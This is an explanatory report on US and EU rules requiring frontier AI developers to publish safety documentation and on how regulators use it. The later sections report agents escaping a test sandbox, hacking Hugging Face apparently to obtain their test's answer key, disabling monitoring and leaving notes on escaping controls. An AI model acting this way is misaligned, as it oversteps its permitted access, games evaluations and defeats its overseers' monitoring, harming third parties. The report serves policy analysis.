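# Who can act on published AI safety documentation, and how its release format matters

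## What AI developers publish about safety, and which rules require it

Frontier AI documentation is the safety documents that developers of the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish or file with an authority. The documents cover what a model can do, which dangers the developer looked for, what the tests found and what the developer does about the results. Most of this documentation began voluntarily. The European Union's rules for model developers have applied since August 2025 and California's since January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

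To act on a safety document, a reader needs the time and expertise to work through it and the power to respond, whether by fining the developer, choosing another supplier, changing a law or alerting someone who can do these things. A regulator with engineers on its staff may be able to do much more with the same document than a start-up with three employees. The form of release also matters, since a confidential filing reaches hardly anyone.

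### The types of document

A system card accompanies a model's release and describes its tests, capabilities, limits and safeguards. "Model card" is the older term and usually means something shorter. California's Senate Bill 53, archived online as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), mentions both only as examples of a "larger document" that may contain the information the state requires. The law sets no length or order of contents, so two developers' cards may cover different topics.

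A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which risks it tests for, what results count as dangerous and what it will do in response. SB 53 calls this a "frontier AI framework" and lists ten topics it must cover, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the use of outside assessors, the response to incidents and the protection of model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy). The developer chooses its own thresholds and decides how to address the other topics, but it must then comply with what it has written.

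SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A buyer may learn from a system card how often a model gives wrong medical advice, but the state does not require developers to publish this.

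By law, developers must publish at least a transparency report with each new model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The largest developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their framework. A developer may publish all this in its system card.

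Incident reports go to an authority. In California they give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the developer's internal use of the model was involved. Only four kinds of event qualify: theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control with the same result, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A model could therefore break into another company's computers without triggering a report, as long as nobody was hurt, the damage stayed under $1 billion and the model had not deceived its developer in that way. Gao Ya (高雅, 2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that in July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models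 had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who steered the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post.

Finally, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Transparency reports are due only when outsiders get access to a model, and a company may use a powerful model internally well before then. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. Like the incident reports, they are exempt from the state's public records law.

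### From voluntary practice to legal duty

OpenAI published a system card with its GPT-4 model in March 2023, and Anthropic published its first safety framework that September. No law required either document, and other developers followed with documents of their own design. California first tried to regulate AI in 2024 with SB 1047, a stricter bill that the legislature passed and the governor vetoed, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

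Governor Gavin Newsom had meanwhile convened a working group of AI experts. In July 2025, State Senator Scott Wiener used its recommendations to turn his bill, SB 53, into a disclosure law for the largest companies, a change he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, lightened the report required of smaller developers, and removed internal-use risk assessments from public disclosure. Only the confidential summary of those assessments remained. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

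The legislature explained in the text of SB 53 that it acted because, although the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, describes a second motive, an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that early rules may be bad ones, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies a role in checking it. John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that develops too fast for prescriptive rules. Both treat disclosure as a first step, and its value depends heavily on whether someone can use the information disclosed.

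### Who must disclose what

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first of the three state laws to require yearly independent audits. All three share what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a "core regulatory template", while the EU's rules are designed differently.

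| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Over 10²⁶ training operations; most duties only above $500 million yearly revenue | Same | Same | All general-purpose models; safety duties generally above 10²⁵ operations |
| Public | Framework; transparency report with each model | Same | Same, plus audit summary and redacted audit report | Summary of training content; summaries of framework and model report where needed |
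| Filed with an authority | Incident reports; internal-use risk summaries | Same, plus ownership and contact statement | Same as New York, plus redacted audit report | Full framework; model report; incident reports |
| Given to downstream developers | Nothing beyond the public documents | Same | Same | Information on capabilities and limits |
| Usual incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm |
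| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

The state laws cover anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Only "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, must publish a framework, summarise their risk assessments and file internal-use summaries. A well-funded company with little revenue could therefore train a frontier model and have to publish only the seven basic items, although it would still have to report critical incidents.

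The state laws mostly don't cover downstream developers, the firms that build products on a model someone else trained. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use, license, host or build applications on others' models are not frontier developers under the New York law. They therefore have no disclosure duties, but they gain no special right to information either, so a small firm in California works from the same public documents as a journalist.

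Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they redacted and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. When a developer materially changes its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification for the change.

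The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* differs slightly from California's law. It requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each framework topic, where California's wording is how it "approaches" them. Filings go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's financial regulator. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having grounds for a reasonable belief that it has occurred. Large developers must also file a statement of their ownership and contact persons. The office may consider further reporting or publication requirements, so the duties could grow without a new statute.

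Illinois has the strongest requirements for checking compliance. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, give the auditor unredacted documents, and publish a summary of the findings with a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, notes in its comparison of the four regimes that the auditor checks whether the developer followed the required processes, and is not required to judge whether the model is safe. The Act also requires large developers to provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, unlike the other two state laws.

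Illinois requires transparency reports from 1 January 2027, because the law sets no later start date for them. Large developers must summarise in these reports the assessments they made under a framework that Illinois will not require until a year later. This mismatch should matter little in practice, because any company large enough to be covered in Illinois already meets the same thresholds in California.

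### The European rules

The EU's rules apply more widely and send more of the detail to the regulator. All providers of general-purpose AI models must prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of their training content and inform the firms that build the model into their products about its capabilities and limits, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic-language account of the European Commission's guidance. Providers of open-source models may be exempt from some of the documentation duties, but not if the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Models on the market before August 2025 have a transition period. The technical documentation is not public, but the Commission can demand it. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the Commission's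 first formal information requests to 29 August 2026.

Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, which in general means models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is a tenth of the American one and applies regardless of the developer's revenue. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, can exempt a model above the threshold or add one below it. Developers can show compliance by signing the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta declined to sign, and companies that don't sign must show compliance by other adequate means. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) quotes Commission guidelines under which these companies should explain their measures, for instance by comparing them with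 the Code's, and may face more requests for information.

A signatory gives the AI Office its full safety framework and, before a model goes on the EU market, a safety and security model report. This report describes the model's architecture and capabilities, and explains how the developer analysed and reduced the risks and why the remaining ones are acceptable. It also covers harmful manipulation, which the state laws do not. The public is entitled only to a summary of each document, and only "if and insofar as" publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. An outsider who wants to read a company's full framework can therefore rely on California's law but not on Europe's, although the AI Office receives a fuller account of each model than any of the three states does.

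European incident reports are also fuller. METR lists reporting deadlines of two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Signatories must analyse the root cause, update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days after that.

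### Changes during 2026

The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Model providers' duties had already applied for a year, and the power to fine them took effect on 2 August as planned (The Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

California's governor signed 22 major privacy and AI bills by the end of September, according to National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws*. Two of them affect who may check a developer's claims. SB 813 creates a framework for independent audits of AI systems and models, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* presents both as additions alongside SB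 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Another of the new laws strengthens the similarly named California AI Transparency Act, which the governor's office describes in *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) as a way for Californians to identify AI-generated material.

The thresholds could change. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

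## The steps between a published document and an action

Laws like SB 53 create transparency by making information available to outsiders, whether or not anyone can use it. Information is actionable for a reader who can find, understand and check it, and use it in a decision they have the power to make. The same page of test results may therefore be actionable for the EU's AI Office and useless to a dentist choosing a chatbot for her practice.

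A reader has to get through six steps between publication and action:

1. Learn that the document exists.
2. Find the relevant passage.
3. Understand it, which may take knowledge of biology, computer security or statistics.
4. Check it, which takes access to the model or the test data, or to someone who has that access.
5. Compare it with a standard, such as a legal duty, a danger threshold or a competitor's result.
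6. Have the power to act: to fine, sue, refuse to buy, legislate, publish, or complain to someone who can do one of these.

One missing step is enough to prevent action. A university virologist might be the best-qualified person in California to judge a developer's summary of the risks from its internal models, but she cannot read it because such summaries are confidential. A state legislator can change the law but may have nobody on staff who can tell a hard test from an easy one.

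A reader who can't complete one of the steps can sometimes rely on another reader who can. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers report safety information to governments, other developers and independent experts. A government recipient would need to keep the information secure, understand it, have the resources and legal authority to respond, and be independent enough to do so impartially. The experts would have no legal authority to respond, but they would advise the officials who do. Independence is a useful addition to the six steps because an official who is able to act may still prefer not to.

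### An invented example

Suppose a developer's system card for a new model reports only that the model scored 62% on a biology test. Almost nobody can act on this result. A biologist doesn't know how hard the questions were, and a journalist can print the number but can't tell readers whether to worry about it. The exception is a rival developer that has run the same test on its own models and can immediately compare the scores.

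Now the developer adds a human baseline, an average score of 41% from thirty working virologists who had an hour and internet access. A biosecurity researcher can act on this by publishing a warning that the model beats specialists on these questions, asking the developer for access, or briefing a legislator's staff. She also knows that answering questions about a virus is easier than growing one, so she won't overstate the result.

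*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting checklist for tests of this kind, has a criterion for baselines. A company fails it by leaving the human scores out of its own report, even if the test's creators published them elsewhere. This seems right, because otherwise every reader has to know about and find the other paper.

The next step is a danger threshold. The developer's safety framework treats any score above 55% as a sign that the model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. An investor, journalist or purchasing manager who knows no biology can now see that the model's score of 62% is above the threshold and ask the company about it. They can't yet accuse the company of breaking a promise, because it hasn't promised to do anything about such a score.

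So the developer adds that, if the model crosses the threshold, it will release the model only with filters that block dangerous questions, and only after its safety board has approved them. An employee who knows that the board never met now has something specific to report. The state can act too, since SB 53 holds large developers to their own frameworks. A hospital can ask for evidence about the filters before it signs a contract. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a real commitment, OpenAI's promise to publish, for major deployments, the scope of its testing, its results in each risk category and "our reasoning for the deployment decision".

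Finally, an independent laboratory repeats the test with its own prompts and gets 64%. The result has barely changed, but many more people can now use it without having to trust the developer, including a three-person start-up, an insurer or a legislator without technical staff. A regulator can also cite it without first repeating the test. If the laboratory had got 80%, people would question the card's accuracy, and customers could ask what the developer's testers had missed.

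None of these additions makes the biology test a good one. STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, and warns that a report can satisfy its checklist even if the tests are badly flawed. If the invented test measures textbook recall, the developer has published a misleading result, even though it is clear and verified.

### The action cycle

Researchers described a similar chain for other products long before frontier AI. In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) summarise their work on targeted transparency, in which a government makes companies disclose standardised information to reduce a specific risk. Calorie counts on menus are an example. They found that the policies that work follow an "action cycle" of information provision, use and response. Consumers have to see the information, understand it and let it affect what they buy. Companies then have to notice the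 change and respond in a way that serves the policy's goal. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) describes this under the heading "A Complex Chain Reaction". The cycle is longer than the six steps above because it includes the company's response, and a reader's action achieves nothing if the company doesn't notice it or responds in the wrong way.

Los Angeles County's hygiene grades for restaurants changed the behaviour of both diners and restaurants. Early research, which Fung, Graham and Weil describe in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C. Hygiene improved measurably, and hospitalisations for food-related illness dropped. County inspectors do the checking, and a diner sees the grade when choosing where to eat, needs no training to understand it, and can easily go somewhere else.

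Other schemes broke down at a single step. *Transparency Policies* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2007), a policy brief from the same project, describes reports on workplace chemicals so technical that most of the workers they should protect can't understand them. Drinking-water reports didn't give comparable measures. American companies reported their toxic pollution, but there was no system for auditing the figures, so nobody knew how accurate they were.

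The brief also lists conditions under which disclosure tends to work: people agree on how to measure the problem, the problem is simple enough to explain to the public, and it is acceptable for the policy to protect some people and not others. AI safety documents meet some of these conditions poorly. The brief illustrates the last condition with leaded petrol. Congress could have required labels and let drivers choose, but it banned the product because it would not accept some communities breathing more lead than others.

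Catastrophic risk from AI looks much more like lead than restaurant hygiene, because a company that reads every system card and buys the safest model is just as exposed to a pandemic that someone starts with a different one. Customers can still put commercial pressure on developers, but regulators, legislators, courts and the press have most of the power to act on these risks. Weil and colleagues warn that when disclosure depends on a collective response, the groups that speak for the public may have agendas of their own. They also advise governments to look for other tools when there is no agreed measure, when nobody can communicate the risk clearly, or when the responsible agency lacks the capacity to run the disclosure scheme.

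### Transparency and accountability

A related literature asks whether disclosure makes powerful institutions answer for what they do. In *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability* (2007), Jonathan Fox, who studies accountability at American University, argued that transparency works through shame, and that "the shameless may not be vulnerable to public exposure". He distinguished clear transparency, which reveals how an institution actually behaves, from opaque transparency, which doesn't. He also distinguished soft accountability, where an institution has to answer questions, from hard accountability, where it can also face sanctions. A developer that publishes a framework and replies to journalists' questions offers soft accountability, and SB 53's penalties add some hard accountability. In *Rethinking what counts as accountability*, Fox later looked for missing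 links in the causal chain between transparency and accountability. *The Uncertain Relationship Between Open Data and Accountability*, an essay on open government data, names two conditions that correspond closely to the ends of the chain: publicity, so that the information reaches people, and political agency, so that they can act on it.

In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticize the ideal of transparency itself. They observe that people sometimes equate being able to see a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it, and they set out ten limitations of the ideal. According to *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025), one of the flawed assumptions Ananny and Crawford identify is that a system will stay the same while people examine it. This is a problem for system cards, since a developer may keep changing a model after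 publishing its card.

On this view, disclosure can also do harm. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) draws on the same critique to warn that information without understanding can create "a false sense of power and agency". Companies may also use disclosure to shift responsibility onto users, and the burden would be heaviest for users without technical training. A small business that receives a long safety document it doesn't understand might be worse off than one that receives nothing, if it stops asking questions or if the supplier later points out that the warning was in the document.

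The experts whose recommendations shaped SB 53 accepted much of this. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) wrote that transparency "does not guarantee accountability or redress" and described it as a means to other goals. They wanted information to be available, shareable, legible and verifiable, and advised policymakers to ask who is best placed to use it. They usually favored the public, arguing that citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to spot harm from a technology and that governments have limited resources. They also recommended independent testing, arguing that developers alone can't fully understand the risks of their own models.

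### Three gaps in disclosure rules

A disclosure law can leave out some of the steps. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies three gaps between training data disclosure laws and their aims. Its main example is AB 2013, a California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data.

The specification gap is the difference between a law's aim and the information it requires. For example, a novelist may want to know whether a company trained a model on her book. AB 2013 requires the company to disclose whether its datasets include copyrighted material, and Google acknowledges in its statement that its datasets may. The novelist can't tell from this whether her own book was used. She would need a service that checks whether a given text is in the training data, and Shen and colleagues note that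 no current policy requires one.

The enforcement gap is the difference between what the law requires and what companies do. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, so enforcement would likely come through California's Unfair Competition Law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. An honest disclosure may invite a copyright lawsuit that costs far more, so a company may rationally choose to break the disclosure law. Advocates often cite food labels as a model for AI, but Shen and colleagues point out that food labeling rules are weakly enforced too. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found in random samples that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped random sampling, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

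Disclosure can fail to have an impact even when a company accurately reports the right facts. Readers may be unable to absorb the information. American home buyers, for example, face 50 different disclosure forms for federal loans. Readers may have no alternative to choose, since most AI developers train on as much of the internet as they can get. Companies can also change their paperwork without changing their practices. After the United States began requiring labels for sesame, an allergen, more foods listed it as an ingredient, because a company is less likely to be penalised for reporting too much sesame than too little.

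Safety documents have almost the same specification gap. SB 53 lets developers choose the form of a risk summary, so "62% on a biology test" with no further detail might well satisfy the law.

Enforcement should work better for safety documents than for training data. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is 400 times higher, and Illinois will require outside audits. Checking is also easier in one respect, because an outsider can often repeat a public test on a model that is on sale, while nobody can reliably work out from a trained model what data went into it. But developers' terms of service often prohibit safety research, as Bommasani and colleagues note, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for protection. Outsiders also can't test a model that a company only uses internally. Developers have just as strong an incentive to be vague as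 they do with training data, because a vague promise is safer for a developer that must do what its framework promises.

The impact gap is different here. Several developers sell broadly similar models, so a business that dislikes one company's safety record can switch, which is harder for someone who objects to a practice the whole industry shares. But switching doesn't protect anyone from a catastrophe. Shen and colleagues suggest writing disclosure rules for intermediaries, such as journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can make complex documents usable for other people. This advice seems at least as good for safety documents, which are harder to read than a list of data sources.

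### The value of publishing before anyone reads

Publication may do some good even if no reader ever gets through all six steps. Weil and colleagues cite research showing that some chemical companies required to disclose their toxic pollution reduced it before the public and the press had reacted. Studies of drinking-water agencies found similar early responses. Kolt and colleagues expect something similar in AI, where a duty to report test results could deter developers from speeding up at the expense of safety. Assuming that someone outside each company verifies its claims, Bommasani and colleagues hope for a "race to the top", in which companies whose precautions are visibly worse than their competitors' come under pressure to improve. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds that disclosure reassures a company's own board members and safety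 staff that it takes the risks of its internal models seriously.

Publication also leaves a record. A court, a historian or a regulator that hires its first engineers three years from now can go back to what a developer wrote today. SB 53 helps by requiring developers to keep unredacted texts for five years. Bommasani and colleagues point to the energy industry, where companies understood the effects of fossil fuels on the climate better than policymakers or the public did, but didn't fully share what they knew.

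These are good reasons to publish, but they depend on someone being able to use the documents eventually. The chemical companies probably acted early because they expected a reaction. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scores AI developers on their openness, notes that despite transparency, organisations often keep their bad practices unless the public or the government pressures them. Organisations also respond to disclosure in unhelpful ways. Weil and colleagues describe hospitals that had to report some aspects of patient safety but not others, which may have raised the risks they didn't have to report or discouraged them from admitting very sick patients.

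An AI developer has even more room for this than a hospital because it chooses many of its own tests and sets its own thresholds, so it could improve its results by picking an easier test. The record's value also depends on what the developer wrote down. A court in 2031 could do no more with a 62% figure with no details than a reader can today, and by then the developer may have withdrawn the model, so nobody could repeat the test.

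## How regulators use the documentation

Regulators can do more with a safety document than other readers because they have legal powers over the company. They first decide how urgent the document is, then question the company. If its voluntary replies fall short, they can order it to supply the missing information, and as a last resort they can fine or sue it. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test. By early December California had sued over the incident, and the European Commission was examining OpenAI's answers to its questions.

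### Receiving and sorting reports

Developers covered by California's SB 53 file their confidential reports with the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where both developers and members of the public can submit reports. A company that discovers someone else's AI agent in its network can therefore alert the state, even if the developer hasn't noticed. Developers usually have 15 days to report an incident, but only 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

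Cal OES then has to decide which reports matter most. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues list how to triage incident information and how detailed safety frameworks should be among the early choices that will affect California for years. They also want the state to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and to strengthen the network of people and organisations that can evaluate models.

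Regulators need detail to triage incident reports. SB 53 requires only a "short and plain statement" of an incident, and an official who reads that a model "left its test environment" can't tell whether it reached an empty server or a hospital's patient records. A longer report would make this clear, but it would take longer to write and read, possibly while the model is still active. The EU's approach of a quick first report with fuller ones later seems better suited to the problem.

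To read such reports, the state also needs people who know how developers test models, and it competes for them with the companies it oversees. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, now works at Cal OES. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-wrote it, has moved to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the report, has moved to OpenAI.

Under SB 53, the attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the rules, but Cal OES and private citizens can't, although employees can sue over retaliation for whistleblowing. An outsider with good evidence that a developer has ignored its own framework therefore has to persuade the attorney general's office to take the case. The statute, as published on the legal database CounselStack, allows the attorney general and Cal OES to pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but they must first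 "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The public records law doesn't cover the reports, so a legislator may never learn that one exists unless one of these two offices shares it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its most advanced models, one of them unreleased, could attack computer systems. The test ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the outside world, and OpenAI had left out the filters that block dangerous cyber work in its public products. The models ran as agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. They escaped the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, apparently to get the answer key to their own test. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a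 half days, according to the allegations in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

OpenAI says it learned of the intrusion only when Hugging Face told it days later, and it announced the incident on 21 July. California had a law on AI incidents, SB 53, and an office ready to receive reports, but the state said the intrusion didn't meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local). Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury, and nobody had reported either.

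State attorneys general turned to older, more general laws. On 3 August fifteen of them, led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. None came from California, New York or Illinois, the three states with frontier AI laws. They wrote that OpenAI may have broken state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. They told OpenAI to preserve eleven kinds of records, including its internal reviews of the incident and any employee complaints about test safeguards, and not to punish whistleblowers. They also asked it to stop this type of test until it could show that it could run one safely. The letter couldn't force OpenAI to hand anything over, but the attorneys general warned that a court could penalise the company for failing to keep the records.

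California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and then served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information. He described it as part of a wider inquiry into cybersecurity incidents at the company and invited anyone who knew of similar incidents to contact the state. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* dates the subpoena to September, while IBTimes UK dates it to October.

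On 16 November, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The cover page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two statutes, neither of which is SB 53. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second covers public nuisance, which is harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that the danger unsafe testing poses to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs its social value.

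Bonta wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both named defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court could count differently, for instance by the number of people a false statement misled. Still, a company of OpenAI's size would probably worry more about a judge supervising its tests than about the penalties.

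OpenAI rejects the accusations. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he told reporters that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and developed a way to identify agents that depart from the company's instructions. No court has ruled on the claims.

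The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, has opened an industry-wide investigation, but Myrow (2026) warned in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that such investigations can take years. California has an advantage because OpenAI is based there, and a court order could also influence OpenAI's rivals.

### What the published documents contributed

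The fifteen attorneys general worked entirely from public material and based their legal demands on OpenAI's own account. In its announcement, OpenAI had mentioned cases in which its models found login details exposed on the internet and used them on other services. The attorneys general quoted this wording and told OpenAI to keep every record of such cases. They also quoted the company's description of its test to define which records to preserve and which tests to stop.

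The attorneys general took the scale of the attack, more than 17,000 separate actions, from Hugging Face's technical timeline. They relied on Reuters for evidence that OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. Reuters' sources said that someone had disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests, and that an agent had apparently left notes for later versions of itself on how to escape the company's controls. These facts matter most to a negligence argument, and the attorneys general did not get them from OpenAI's announcement.

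The letter mentions no system card or safety framework, probably because system cards and SB 53's transparency reports are published when a model is released, while this incident happened inside the company with an unreleased model. The confidential summary of internal-use risks could have covered the danger beforehand, but attorneys general in Iowa or Texas have no access to it unless California shares it.

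Bonta's complaint makes more use of what OpenAI had published. He cites nearly a decade of the company's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks to argue that it could have foreseen this one. He claims that it misled the public because its assurances of robust monitoring and secure test environments did not match what happened. He also cites OpenAI's October report, published after the incident, that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and its research published a month later, which found more capable models harder to supervise.

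Safety documents can help a regulator even when they are vague or contain no useful test results. A published warning shows what a company knew, and a court can compare a published promise with the company's conduct.

This use of documents could discourage candour. OpenAI voluntarily published research on how hard its models are to supervise, and Bonta cited it in a lawsuit against the company. Another developer's lawyers might well advise against publishing something similar. But Bonta also complains in the lawsuit about OpenAI's lack of transparency, so publishing less doesn't protect a developer either. The best protection for a candid developer might be a court or regulator that treats prompt disclosure as a reason for leniency.

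### What OpenAI did not publish

The largest gap is in the number of incidents. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such cases, about a third, according to *California kiện OpenAI vì cáo buộc vi phạm an ninh mạng* in the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô.

Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK points out that the company itself reported these cases and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. Many may have been minor, though others clearly weren't. Myrow describes a case in June, before the Hugging Face attack, in which an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics. Bonta also alleges that groups of agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems.

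OpenAI says it has identified no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face incident. It may be right, but the state can't check this without details of the others. In effect, OpenAI has sorted the incidents by severity itself and given the attorney general the result. Bonta's central complaint about the investigation is that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about "the full universe of incidents known to the company".

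According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI responded to the state's subpoenas with some publicly available information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. If this is accurate, much of what the state obtained with its strongest investigative tool was already public. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the Attorney General's office several times.

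A lawsuit gives the state another way to get the information. In discovery, the stage before trial, each side can demand documents and testimony from the other, and a judge can enforce the demands. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that this could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow added, from her own reporting on Silicon Valley companies, that court cases can reveal a good deal about how they work, but only if the parties don't settle before trial. A settlement might therefore improve OpenAI's testing while leaving other developers, researchers and the public without the facts.

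### The European inquiries

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission more direct powers to question developers. According to Mondaq, Article 91 lets the Commission's AI Office send a provider a formal request for documents. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers aren't sufficient, Article 92 lets the office test the model itself. Violating the Act can cost a provider 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

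The first requests, of 29 August, came in two sets. One dealt with security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to a larger group of more than 30 companies that hadn't published a detailed summary of their training data and hadn't taken part in informal talks with the office. Checking for a missing summary takes almost no expertise, because an official only has to look on the company's website. This makes a duty to publish a particular document much easier to enforce than a requirement that the document be good.

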